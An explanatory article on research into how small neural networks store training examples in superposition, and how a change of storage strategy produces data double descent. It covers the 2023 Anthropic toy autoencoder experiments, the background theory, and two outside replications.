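# Training examples in superposition: memorization and double descent in small neural networks

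## Features, superposition, memorization and double descent

A neural network memorizes when it stores particular training examples, as distinct from the regularities those examples share with other data from the same source. Memorization is easy to notice when a language model recites a page of text word for word, but harder to identify inside the network. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examined very small networks and found that they stored training examples as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions than examples. The paper's account combines two ideas with separate histories. Superposition lets a network represent more things than it has dimensions. Double descent is a pattern in which error on new data falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again.

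### Autoencoders and overfitting

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This is nontrivial because the input must pass through a middle layer that holds fewer numbers than the input does. A network with 10,000 inputs and 2 numbers in the middle layer cannot pass everything along, so the middle layer shows which parts of the data the network keeps.

The weights are the adjustable numbers that connect one layer to the next. Training starts them at random values and changes them over thousands of small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For an autoencoder, the loss is usually the squared difference between input and output. The training loss is measured on the examples the network trains on. The test loss, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the network, is measured on new examples from the same source.

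A network overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample, so that its training loss is low but its test loss is high. Memorization is a related concept that researchers define in several competing ways. Roughly, a network has memorized an example if it does well on that example only because the example was in the training set. A network can memorize without overfitting. For example, a language model that recites a famous speech has memorized it, but few users would call that a fault.

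Henighan and colleagues first consider the crudest way a network could hold such a text, a lookup table with one neuron for each memorized text. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it fires when its input matches the pattern in its weights. Here, each neuron fires when the preceding words match its text, and its outgoing weights then push the output towards the right continuation. This would work, but it would be extremely wasteful. A layer of 10,000 neurons could hold at most 10,000 texts, and doing so would leave no neurons for grammar or arithmetic. Each neuron would also output zero for almost every input.

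The detectors can share space, though, because they never have to fire together. No two of the texts occur in the same place at the same time.

### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that varies separately from others, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The numbers in a layer define a point in space, and the point's distance along a feature's direction is the strength of that feature. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more than m features by using directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others.

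Two mathematical results suggest that this could work well in large networks. First, the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Second, in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, one can often recover a long list of numbers from a shorter summary if most of the numbers are zero.

Nobody has a master list of the features in a photograph, so Elhage and colleagues made artificial data in which they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network is an autoencoder that they call the ReLU output model:

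h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns that turns the n numbers of x into the m numbers of h, the hidden vector. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that belongs to feature i. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, then h equals Wᵢ. The transpose Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns exchanged. It turns h back into n numbers, each of which measures how far h extends along one feature's direction. The bias b adds one constant to each output. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between pairs of features, and these overlaps cause the interference.

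Without the ReLU, the model does not use superposition. It keeps the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would, and drops the rest. A feature's importance is the weight of its error in the loss. With the ReLU, whether the model uses superposition depends on how sparse the features are. The opening example in Elhage and colleagues' paper has five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features are dense, meaning rarely zero, the model gives the two most important features an axis each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents four features, in pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

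In the pentagon arrangement, five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, the readings along the five directions are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which is correct because those features are off. A negative bias pushes the false readings of 0.31 below zero, and slightly longer weight vectors make up for the amount the bias subtracts from feature 1. This correction is imperfect because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals.

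When features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions largely cancel, and the remainder points exactly at feature 2, which lies between them. The readings are 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0.19 for each of the two that are present. The network gets this input badly wrong, so the pentagon is useful only if such collisions are rare. If each feature is active half the time, 81 percent of inputs have two or more of the five features active. That falls to 8 percent at 90 percent sparsity, and to about one in 100,000 at the 99.9 percent sparsity that Henighan and colleagues used.

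To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of feature i's vector, which is near zero if the model ignores the feature. Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The denominator projects every feature, including i itself, onto that direction and sums the squares, so it measures how many features share the direction. A feature with an axis to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension and the five together use exactly two dimensions. In a larger model, with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, including 3/4 for features arranged as tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles.

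*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats capacity, a closely related quantity, as a limited amount that training divides among features. Many features end up with either nothing or a full dimension. Features share dimensions only when giving any one of them slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same significant amount.

These results come from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. The evidence from language models has since become more mixed. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate superposed features by re-expressing a layer's activity in terms of many rarely active directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons give an equally sparse description of a model's computation. This finding doesn't rule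 out superposition, but it weakens the case that researchers must undo superposition before they can interpret anything in a language model.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test loss can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The first fall and the rise form the U-shaped curve behind textbook advice on overfitting. The loss falls at first because a larger model can express more of the real structure in the data, then rises because the model can also fit accidental patterns. It peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit its training data. Past the threshold the loss falls again, often to below the bottom of the U. The paper used this second fall to explain why the networks that practitioners routinely train,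 which are large enough to fit every training example exactly, often predict well.

In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a weighted sum of fixed random functions, varying the number of functions. With 10,000 functions, one per image, the fit became exact but had no predictive ability. With more functions, its predictions improved dramatically. Their explanation is that a model at this threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, even if that fit is contorted, while a much larger model has many, and the training procedure settles on a smooth one. They also fitted ten points on a graph, once with 40 random functions and once with 4,000. Both curves pass through all ten points, but the larger model's curve is visibly smoother, and its coefficients have an overall size of about 159 on their scale, compared with 695 for the smaller one. The blog post *Deep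 Double Descent* (2019) gives a similar demonstration with a polynomial of degree 1,000, which passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

Researchers observed double descent before it had a name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) collects early examples, including theoretical work by Manfred Opper and others and plots of error against the number of training examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates the first observation to about three decades before the name. It also shows the same curve for a linear model and a modern image network, so the cause of double descent can't be specific to neural networks.

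Model size is only one of the quantities that can produce the peak. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that training time and the amount of data can do it too:

- **Model size.** They trained image classifiers of increasing width on a data set in which 15 percent of the labels were wrong. Test error fell, rose around the width at which the network could just fit the training set, and fell again.
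- **Training time.** In a single large network, test error fell early in training, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell once more.
- **Data.** With the network and training procedure held constant, adding examples can carry the network from fitting everything easily to barely fitting, and test loss can rise on the way.

They relate these through effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. Test error peaks where this number is close to T, the number of training examples. A larger network or longer training raises the complexity above T, and more data raises T above the complexity.

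In data double descent, training on more data can make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger set generally gave better results, but it gave worse ones over a range of model sizes. Fitting 18,000 pairs takes a larger model than fitting 4,000, so test error peaked at a larger model size, and the models in that range were at this peak.

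The peak is not always a problem in practice. It is strongest when some training labels are wrong, and in several of the experiments with clean labels it flattened into a plateau. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent should disappear under common training practice, which includes stopping before the training error reaches zero, and studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not show it. Double descent is of interest here because a peak in test loss suggests that a model is changing how it handles its data.

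### A worked example in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to allow an exact formula. Suppose a response is a weighted sum of d input numbers, plus random noise with variance σ². The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, meaning independent draws from the standard bell curve, so no direction in the input space is special. The task is to recover the d weights from T examples. If T is at least d, least squares gives a single answer. If T is smaller, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and the standard choice is the minimum-norm fit, the one with the shortest weight vector. Nakkiran (2019) notes in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that gradient descent also reaches this fit if it starts from zero.

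Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the expected test error for every T. Noise in the training responses contributes a variance term:

σ²T/(d − T − 1) when T is below d − 1

σ²d/(T − d − 1) when T is above d + 1

For the three values of T in between, the expected error is infinite. When T is below d, there is error even without noise, because the T examples carry no information about the component of the true weight vector orthogonal to all of them. On average, this component makes up a fraction 1 − T/d of the vector's squared length.

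The table gives the figures for d = 100. The last column uses a true weight vector of squared length 1 and σ² = 0.04, the values from one of Belkin, Hsu and Xu's plots. It excludes the noise in the test responses, which no fit can predict.

| Examples T | Variance term | Share of signal missed | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 ≈ 1.02σ² | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 95 | 95/4 = 23.75σ² | 0.05 | 1.00 |
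| 105 | 100/4 = 25σ² | 0 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 100/99 ≈ 1.01σ² | 0 | 0.04 |

Setting every weight to zero, which requires no data, gives an excess error of 1 on this scale. Fitting the weights to 95 or 105 examples does no better. With these numbers, the error falls to a low of about 0.37 at T = 79, then rises, and doesn't drop below that level again until T = 112, so the 33 additional examples barely reduce it.

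The peak comes from directions in the weight space that the data barely determine. Nakkiran explains it by considering what one new example adds. When there are few examples, a new one points mostly in a direction the others don't cover, but when T is close to d, it lies almost entirely within their span. The 100th example has only one direction that the others don't cover. Its component along that direction has a typical size of 1, but about one time in twelve it is smaller than 0.1. An exact fit still has to reproduce the example's response, including the noise, and can do so only by moving the weights along this direction. With σ² = 0.04 the noise has a typical size of 0.2, so a component of 0.1 means moving the weights by 2, twice the length of the true weight vector. The model then fits the training examples exactly but makes large errors on new inputs. At T = 50 there are no such barely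 determined directions. At T = 200 enough examples bear on each direction for the noise to average out.

The peak is all variance, the part of the error that depends on which training examples happened to be sampled. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) finds no conflict between double descent and the classical split of error into bias and variance. Double descent is surprising only because variance can rise and then fall again. Penalizing long weight vectors prevents the spike in variance, and at the best penalty strength double descent disappears, a result that Belkin and colleagues credit to Trevor Hastie and co-workers.

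### A mess or a lookup table

The regression example also shows how a model can store its data. The minimum-norm weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs. When T is far below d, those inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the coefficient on each is close to that example's response divided by d. The weight vector is then a kind of lookup table, with T entries added together into one list of d numbers, and presenting a training input retrieves its entry. As T approaches d, the entries overlap more, until every coefficient depends on every response and no term in the sum stores only one example.

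Nobody had a comparable description for neural networks with a nonlinear step. Henighan and colleagues observed that overfitting was a central problem of machine learning and that researchers had little idea of what happens mechanically when a network overfits or memorizes. The pessimistic possibility was that the weights shift slightly to accommodate each example, and that no description of the result is shorter than the weights themselves. Alternatively, the network might store a lookup table in superposition. A detector for one particular example is about as sparse as a feature can be, and two such detectors never need to be active together, so superposition should cause minimal interference between them.

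## The 2023 experiment on small autoencoders

Henighan and colleagues looked for such a lookup table in the ReLU output model. Earlier work on this model had assumed unlimited data, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorize. The new experiment trained the model repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples. Chris Olah, a co-author, had predicted that in roughly this setup the model would treat the examples as features. It did, but only after Tom Henighan carefully tuned the training settings, and Henighan and colleagues say they chose the task to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

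### The data

The experiment generates inputs in the same way as the earlier work, but with n = 10,000 features and sparsity S = 0.999, so an average example has ten active features. Every example is then rescaled to length 1, meaning the squares of its numbers add up to 1. All features have equal importance.

The aim was to make the training examples behave like ideal features. In the experiments, models treated examples as features most clearly when the examples were orthogonal (at right angles to one another) and similar in length. Two examples are orthogonal if no feature is active in both, and high sparsity makes this true of about 99 pairs in 100 at these settings. The large n avoids the trivial case where storing an example is the same as storing a feature. With 1,000 features at the same sparsity, the average example would have only one active feature.

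Rescaling gives the input vectors equal lengths. The authors would have preferred to use enough features to make the lengths nearly equal without rescaling, but this would have required inconveniently long inputs. A rough calculation supports this. With ten active features, the squared length before rescaling has an average of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 percent of the average would take about 700 active features, which at the same sparsity means inputs with about 700,000 entries.

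Equal lengths matter because the model compresses with W and decompresses with its transpose. A network with separate weights for the two steps could memorize examples of unequal length, although its hidden vectors would form slightly less perfect shapes. The researchers think separate weights are probably closer to most real networks, so the neat shapes in their plots depend partly on the simplification of using W for both steps.

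### The training

Most of the models have m = 2 hidden dimensions, so each hidden vector can be plotted as a point in the plane. But Elhage and colleagues had found that models with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train by gradient descent than models with three, and they got clean results only by fitting each model several times and keeping the best fit. In some experiments, Henighan and colleagues also restarted from new random weights and kept the run with the lowest training loss. Some runs on small training sets still failed, leaving the points on two circles of different sizes that never merged.

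The loss is the squared error, summed over features and averaged over examples:

L = (1/T) Σₓ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Training consists of 50,000 updates with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight and also shrinks all the weights slightly as it goes. This shrinking is called weight decay. The main settings, and the reasons for them, are as follows:

- **Full batches.** Every update uses the whole training set. Networks usually train on small random batches, but a given feature is active in only one example in 1,000, so a batch of 100 would miss it nine times out of ten. The updates would then be very noisy.
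- **Learning rate.** The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, climbs to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then follows a cosine curve down to zero. The authors report that the schedule, the full batches and the large number of updates all seem to matter. Marius Hobbhahn, who reran the experiment on a smaller scale for *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* (2023), confirms that the schedule makes a difference.
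- **Weight decay.** This is set at 0.01. Double descent is strongest when weight decay is low, so a much higher setting could have hidden the effect.
- **Four training sets per size.** For each T, the authors drew four random training sets, trained a model on each and averaged the test losses. Some samples happen to be easy to memorize, for instance because all their examples are orthogonal, while others favour generalization. A single sample could have produced a peak by luck.

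In the LessWrong discussion *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one author said the problem "wasn't specifically tuned for overfitting / memorization". This is hard to reconcile with the paper. The model and basic task came from the earlier work on superposition, but the authors chose the sparsity, rescaling and training schedule to bring out memorization. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can store examples in superposition, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

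### Polygons of examples, pentagons of features

A trained model with two hidden dimensions can be drawn by plotting either the 10,000 columns of W, which gives one point per feature, or the hidden vectors hᵢ = WXᵢ, which gives one point per training example Xᵢ.

When the training set is small, the plot of features is a disordered scatter, while the plot of examples is a regular polygon with T corners, one for each example. The model has arranged its training set in an orderly way, but this is not visible in the plot of features.

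Some of the disorder is probably not meaningful, because training does little to determine where most of the points in the scatter lie. By calculation, ten training examples contain only about 100 of the 10,000 features between them. For the other 9,900, the training loss depends only on whether the output is zero, and a negative bias can keep it at zero for a wide range of weights.

Henighan and colleagues find the polygon intuitive, because when T is far below n, fitting T examples into two dimensions must be easier than fitting n features. The ReLU and the biases let the model distinguish one corner from its neighbours. They contrast a datapoint feature, a direction that responds to one training example, with a generalizing feature, which represents a property many examples share. They then propose what they call a naive mechanistic theory, which they expect to be too simple, that a model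 memorizes and overfits when it operates on datapoint features instead of generalizing ones.

With a large training set, the plot of features becomes the orderly one. Five features form a pentagon, and the model largely ignores the other 9,995. All the features are equally common and important, so which five the model keeps is presumably random.

The hidden vectors also form a pentagon, but for a different reason. About 99.5 percent of examples contain none of the five chosen features, and their hidden vectors stay near the centre. Most of the rest contain exactly one, so their hidden vectors lie on the line from the centre to that feature's corner. About one example in 100,000 contains two or more, and the hidden vectors for these lie off the lines.

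A pentagon in the plot of examples can come from storing either training examples or features. Each arm is a single training example at T = 5, but a feature shared by about ten examples at T = 10,000. To tell the two cases apart, one also needs the plot of features or a measure of how much room each example gets.

### Data dimensionality

The feature dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues measures how much of the hidden space a feature has to itself. Henighan and colleagues apply the same formula to training examples, with hidden vectors in place of the columns of W:

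D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is the hidden vector of example i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all T examples, including i. As with features, a score of 1 means an example has a direction to itself.

For a regular polygon the score is m/T. Suppose that T hidden vectors, with T at least 3, all have length r and point to the corners. The angle between corner i and corner j is a multiple of 360/T degrees; call it θⱼ. The numerator is r², and the denominator is

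Σⱼ r² cos² θⱼ = (r²/2) Σⱼ (1 + cos 2θⱼ) = r²T/2

because the terms cos 2θⱼ cancel around the polygon. Dividing gives 2/T, which is m/T for m = 2. Each of five examples in a pentagon gets 0.4 of a dimension, and each of thirty examples gets 0.067. The length r has dropped out, so the score depends only on the shape of the arrangement.

The scores of all T examples add up to at most m, and in a regular polygon they add up to exactly m, so in that sense the polygon wastes no space. However, a score of m/T does not prove that the points form a regular polygon. Six examples placed in three coinciding pairs, at the corners of a triangle, would also score 2/6 each, even though the model could not tell the members of a pair apart. The formula tests whether the vectors have equal lengths and balanced directions, but the plots are needed to show that the corners are distinct.

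The original formula, applied to the features of a model with a large training set, gives the five pentagon features scores noticeably below the 2/5 they would have in a clean pentagon. The authors attribute this to the other 9,995 features, whose tiny contributions add up in the denominator. A quick calculation makes this plausible. If the five have length 1 and each of the others has length 0.01 in a random direction, the others add about 0.5 to a denominator of 2.5, and the score falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If the others have length 0.02, the score falls to 0.22.

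One advantage of data dimensionality is that it doesn't require a list of the network's true features, which nobody knows for a real network. It uses the training examples instead, which the developers do know. Olah tried a variant of the measure on a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

### As the training set grows

The table shows how the data themselves change with T. The figures are calculations from the design, not measurements on trained models.

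| Training examples T | Features that appear at least once | Average appearances per feature | Other examples that share a feature with a given one | m/T for m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.067 |
| 700 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.0029 |
| 5,000 | 9,900 | 5 | 50 | 0.0004 |

At T = 30, most examples share no features with any other example, so a model has almost nothing to generalize from. At T = 5,000, nearly every feature has appeared several times alongside different features, so a model could in principle separate it from them. The examples also overlap too much at T = 5,000 to count as orthogonal.

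The trained models reflect this change in the data. For small T, the data dimensionalities lie on the line m/T, and the feature dimensionalities are all small. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, reports that this pattern breaks at around T = 700. Beyond that point, the examples no longer share the space evenly, but no feature has a large share yet. At around T = 5,000, the dimensionalities of five features jump to high values and the pentagon appears.

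The evidence for a change of strategy is the break with the m/T line and the jump in five of the feature scores. Low data dimensionality on large training sets is not informative by itself. The scores can't add up to more than 2, so the average among 5,000 examples is at most 0.0004 whatever the model does.

The authors also tracked the lengths of the vectors, which data dimensionality does not measure. Both the hidden vectors and the columns of W are longest at around T = 30, then shorten rapidly in the middle range and level off. The overall sizes of the weight matrix and bias follow the same trend, although Jermyn describes the weights in the paper's plot as closer to a plateau between 100 and 1,000 examples. He also notes that the bias starts smaller than the weights, becomes larger as the training set grows, and drops below them again once the model generalizes.

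The rise makes sense if the model is building polygons. The more corners a polygon has, the closer together they lie, and separating them takes longer vectors and more strongly negative biases. A pentagon of features has wide gaps, so much smaller weights are enough.

Henighan and colleagues could not say what the models were doing in the middle range, which they called messier and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later attributed much of the messiness to failed optimization.

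### The bump in test loss

The test loss, averaged over the four models at each T, has a clear bump between the two regimes. Over part of the range, training on more examples makes the model worse at reconstructing new ones. This is data double descent, and the experiment also shows what the model stores on either side of the peak.

The bump is surprising because an autoencoder's target is its own input, so it has no labels that could be wrong. The peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found in image classifiers were strongest when some of the training labels were wrong, and the variance term in the regression example is proportional to the noise in the responses. Henighan and colleagues argue that compression acts as the noise in the autoencoder. No linear projection can fit 10,000 features into two numbers, even if the features are extremely sparse, so the model always loses part of each example.

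Regression supports this argument. If the fitted model omits some of the inputs that drive the response, and the inputs are independent Gaussians, the squared weights of the missing inputs add to σ² in the variance formula. The test error then peaks at the threshold even when the responses contain no noise, because an exact fit has to account for effects that the model can't express. The two-dimensional autoencoder is in a similar position with nearly all of its 10,000 features. This is an analogy, since the regression formula doesn't cover a model with a ReLU and shared weights, but the regression case shows that noiseless data can produce a peak.

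### How large the bump is

Every example has length 1, so a model that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1. Jermyn puts the paper's losses in the middle range at about 1.01, so these models are about 1 percent worse than one that ignores its input.

The possible gains are even smaller than that. Henighan and colleagues do not give a figure for them, but one can be calculated from the design. All the features are statistically identical, so each accounts for 1/10,000 of the loss. A model that reconstructed five of them perfectly and output zero for the rest would remove 0.05 percent of the loss and score 0.9995.

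The biases can lower the loss a little further. A feature's average value is about 0.00027, and a model that always output this value for every feature would lower its loss by roughly 0.07 percent without using the hidden layer. Combining the two reductions brings the loss to about 0.9988, which is close to the best that a model with five features in two dimensions could do.

On these figures, the bump is about 20 times as tall as the benefit of representing five features, so nearly all of the second descent is recovery from the bump. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors defends the generalizing solution as the only one that does better than random on new data. The figures are consistent with that claim, but the margin is about 0.1%.

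The test-loss curve is useful because it marks where the model's internal arrangement changes. It does not show the model becoming good at its task, since no model with two hidden dimensions can be good at this task. The authors seem to see the curve this way too. In a LessWrong comment, one of them calls the double descent "really just the cherry on the cake" and treats the existence of the two regimes as the important result.

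### More hidden dimensions

The bump could be due to the choice of m = 2, where optimization is known to be unreliable. To test this, Henighan and colleagues varied T and m together, training four models for each combination and keeping the other settings the same. They then plotted the average test loss as a two-dimensional map.

In some regions of the map, adding training examples raises the test loss, and in others, adding hidden dimensions does. Double descent therefore appears along both axes, as it did for Nakkiran and colleagues in much larger networks. The bump also persisted above m = 3, where training gave much more consistent results. This is better evidence than the curve for m = 2 alone, because the optimizer handles these models reasonably well.

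The extra dimensions don't change the scale of the task much. If four dimensions held ten features, the same ratio as the pentagon's five features in two dimensions, reconstructing all ten perfectly would still remove only 0.1 percent of the loss.

### Weight decay and training time

A closer study of the training settings used m = 4 instead, where failed runs are much rarer. It first varied only the weight decay. Less weight decay made the bump larger, and raising it to 1.0 removed the bump.

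A weight decay of 1.0 is very strong. In the usual version of AdamW, each update multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Over the full schedule, a weight that received no other updates would keep about 78 percent of its starting value at the paper's normal setting of 0.01. At 1.0 it would keep less than a ten-billionth, so only weights that are continually reinforced by the data can stay much above zero.

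They then returned the weight decay to 0.01 and varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was a single update because they used full batches. The learning rate still rose over the first 5 percent of training and then fell along a cosine curve, so shorter runs went through the same schedule in fewer updates. More epochs produced a larger bump.

Both results match earlier findings. Nakkiran and colleagues observed double descent in many kinds of network trained without regularization (penalties such as weight decay) or early stopping, and in linear regression an optimally tuned penalty on long weight vectors removes the peak. This agreement is some reassurance that the bump in the toy model is a real case of double descent and doesn't just look like one.

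Weight decay may also work in a second way in this model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses it to control the amount of superposition in a version of the same toy model. High weight decay could thus remove the bump by damping the weights' response to chance patterns, as in regression, or by changing how many examples and features the model stores. The test loss curves at m = 4 fit either explanation. They also show that the height of the bump depends heavily on the training recipe, so the figure of 1.01 applies to one combination of weight decay and training time.

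## Replications and the revised account of the middle regime

Two outside researchers reran the experiment, and Henighan and colleagues published the researchers' comments alongside the paper. Both researchers found polygons of examples, pentagons of features and a stretch of poor test loss in between. The location of this middle stretch and how bad the loss became there depended on who trained the models. Half a year later, Henighan and colleagues worked out how better-trained models behave in this range.

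### Two replications

Jermyn followed the paper's description for models with two hidden dimensions. The plots looked much like the originals, but three of the numbers did not match.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime starts at | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Models store features from | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
| Average appearances per feature by then | 5 | 20 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

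Jermyn repeated the runs and the differences persisted. He suspected that they were related, but could not find their source.

A model that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1, so a loss of 5,000 means that Jermyn's worst models produced outputs about 70 times as long as the correct ones. The typical error is about 0.7 on each of the 10,000 outputs, although nearly all of them should be zero and the active ones around 0.3.

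One possible reason two similar setups could differ so much is that the weights act twice, through WᵀW, so doubling them quadruples the readings and can multiply the squared error by sixteen. As long as a negative bias outweighs the readings, the ReLU outputs zero and the loss stays close to 1. Once the readings exceed the bias, the loss can grow very quickly. Jermyn's largest biases were about three times the size of the paper's, so his models may have been further into this range, but nobody has confirmed it.

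The authors replied that some training setting must differ between the two setups, though they didn't know which. They were not very concerned, because in a toy problem they cared only that the transition exists, not where it falls. That reasoning is fair for the location but less reassuring about the loss, because the bump in test loss is the paper's evidence for double descent, and its height differed by a factor of several thousand between two attempts at the same experiment.

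Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, shrank the problem tenfold to 1,000 features and set sparsity to 0.99, so that an average example still had ten active features. He saw the same progression from polygons to pentagons, and the double descent came ten times earlier than in the original. When scaled back up, his transition agrees with the paper's and not with Jermyn's, which suggests that the unexplained difference lies in Jermyn's setup.

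Hobbhahn also changed the network. In one version he gave the two layers separate weights and biases and put a ReLU between them, which is closer to the layers inside a language model:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂h + b₂

Double descent appeared here too, and the dimensionalities of examples and features followed a similar pattern. He counted an output as correct if its largest value was in the same position as the input's largest value, and accuracy on new examples rose above chance after the transition. The geometry was different, however. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the bias has to shift the circle of hidden vectors towards the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, and near the transition the vectors formed a horseshoe instead of a circle.

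These runs also explain part of the disorder in the plots of features. With small training sets, many of the feature directions filled a rectangle around the origin. Hobbhahn found that these features never occurred in the training data, so training had left their weights at their starting values. He used PyTorch, which by default draws starting weights from a uniform distribution, and this produces a rectangle. When he drew them from a normal distribution instead, the directions filled a round area.

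In another version, Hobbhahn replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which depends on how much probability a model assigns to the right answer. The network had no ReLU and was trained to identify the largest feature in the input. The test loss again had a clear second peak, and the test accuracy curve was roughly its mirror image. During the transition, the feature directions formed a square instead of a circle. The square still appeared when he softened the labels, and neither the separate weights nor the initialization caused it.

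He analyzed one of these models, trained on 500 examples, which got every training example right and every test example wrong. Its output weights lie on a circle. Each hidden vector in effect rotates and stretches this circle, and adding the biases then gives the correct answer the highest score. He could not fully explain why the input weights form a square, and he regarded the arrangement as a special case that probably doesn't occur in real networks.

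When the inputs are orthogonal and each has its own neuron, the network memorizes them in a lookup table that can be read directly from the weights. Hobbhahn could still read the table in a network with 20 inputs and 10 neurons, but this soon became much harder in more complicated networks, and he found no reliable method for recovering the entries. He suspects that some parts of memorization will stay messy. The tidy polygons therefore come from a favourable case, with nearly orthogonal examples and a hidden layer small enough to draw. A larger network could hold the same kind of table even if no one can read it.

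Hobbhahn concluded that double descent is fairly regular and that researchers should expect it in many settings. All of his settings used variations on the same artificial data, though, and not every autoencoder behaves this way. *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* (2023) describes autoencoders, also trained on artificial data, whose test loss never showed double descent as the layer widths varied. A linear autoencoder didn't show it either. Many of the nonlinear networks fit their training data exactly, so they had crossed the threshold where a peak might be expected, but this may have been possible only for those without a bottleneck. The toy model always has a very tight bottleneck, and Henighan and colleagues attribute their bump to error from compression. The two results are compatible, but together they suggest that the bump depends on the bottleneck and isn't a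 general property of autoencoders.

### How often a feature must appear

Jermyn asked the authors what determines the training-set size at which models begin to store features. They offered two hypotheses. Models might switch when they can no longer hold their examples in superposition, for instance because weight decay keeps the weights too short for a polygon with so many corners. Or models might switch once each feature has occurred several times in different combinations, which lets a model tell features apart.

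If weight decay sets the limit, models with stronger weight decay should switch to storing features at a smaller training-set size. Jermyn trained models with different amounts of weight decay and recorded the highest dimensionality of any feature in each one, which jumps when the model begins to store features. The jump occurred at the same training-set size regardless of weight decay.

The second hypothesis predicts that the switch depends on T(1−S), the average number of times a feature appears in the training set. A feature that has appeared only once is hard to separate from the nine or so others in the same example, because they have always occurred together. After ten appearances, it should have occurred with about 90 other features, hardly any of them more than once. Jermyn trained models at very different sparsities and plotted the highest feature dimensionality against T(1−S). The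 jumps lined up at roughly ten appearances, which corresponds to 10,000 examples at a sparsity of 0.999 and 1,000 at 0.99.

The rule is only approximate, since the paper's own models switched at about 5 appearances and the models in Jermyn's replication at about 20. Hobbhahn's tenfold shift also fits the rule, but it is weaker evidence than Jermyn's test because he reduced the number of features at the same time. With ten active features out of 1,000, two examples are ten times as likely to overlap as with ten out of 10,000. His models could therefore have switched early because features recurred sooner or because the examples stopped being orthogonal sooner.

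Jermyn did not think the number of appearances explained everything. In models with more hidden dimensions, the curves for different sparsities lined up less cleanly. The highest feature dimensionalities also declined as the training set grew beyond the switch, and he had no explanation for this. His test of weight decay was also narrower than the hypothesis it addressed. It counts against the idea that weight decay limits how many examples a model can store, but the limit could have another cause, such as an optimizer that fails to find a good arrangement.

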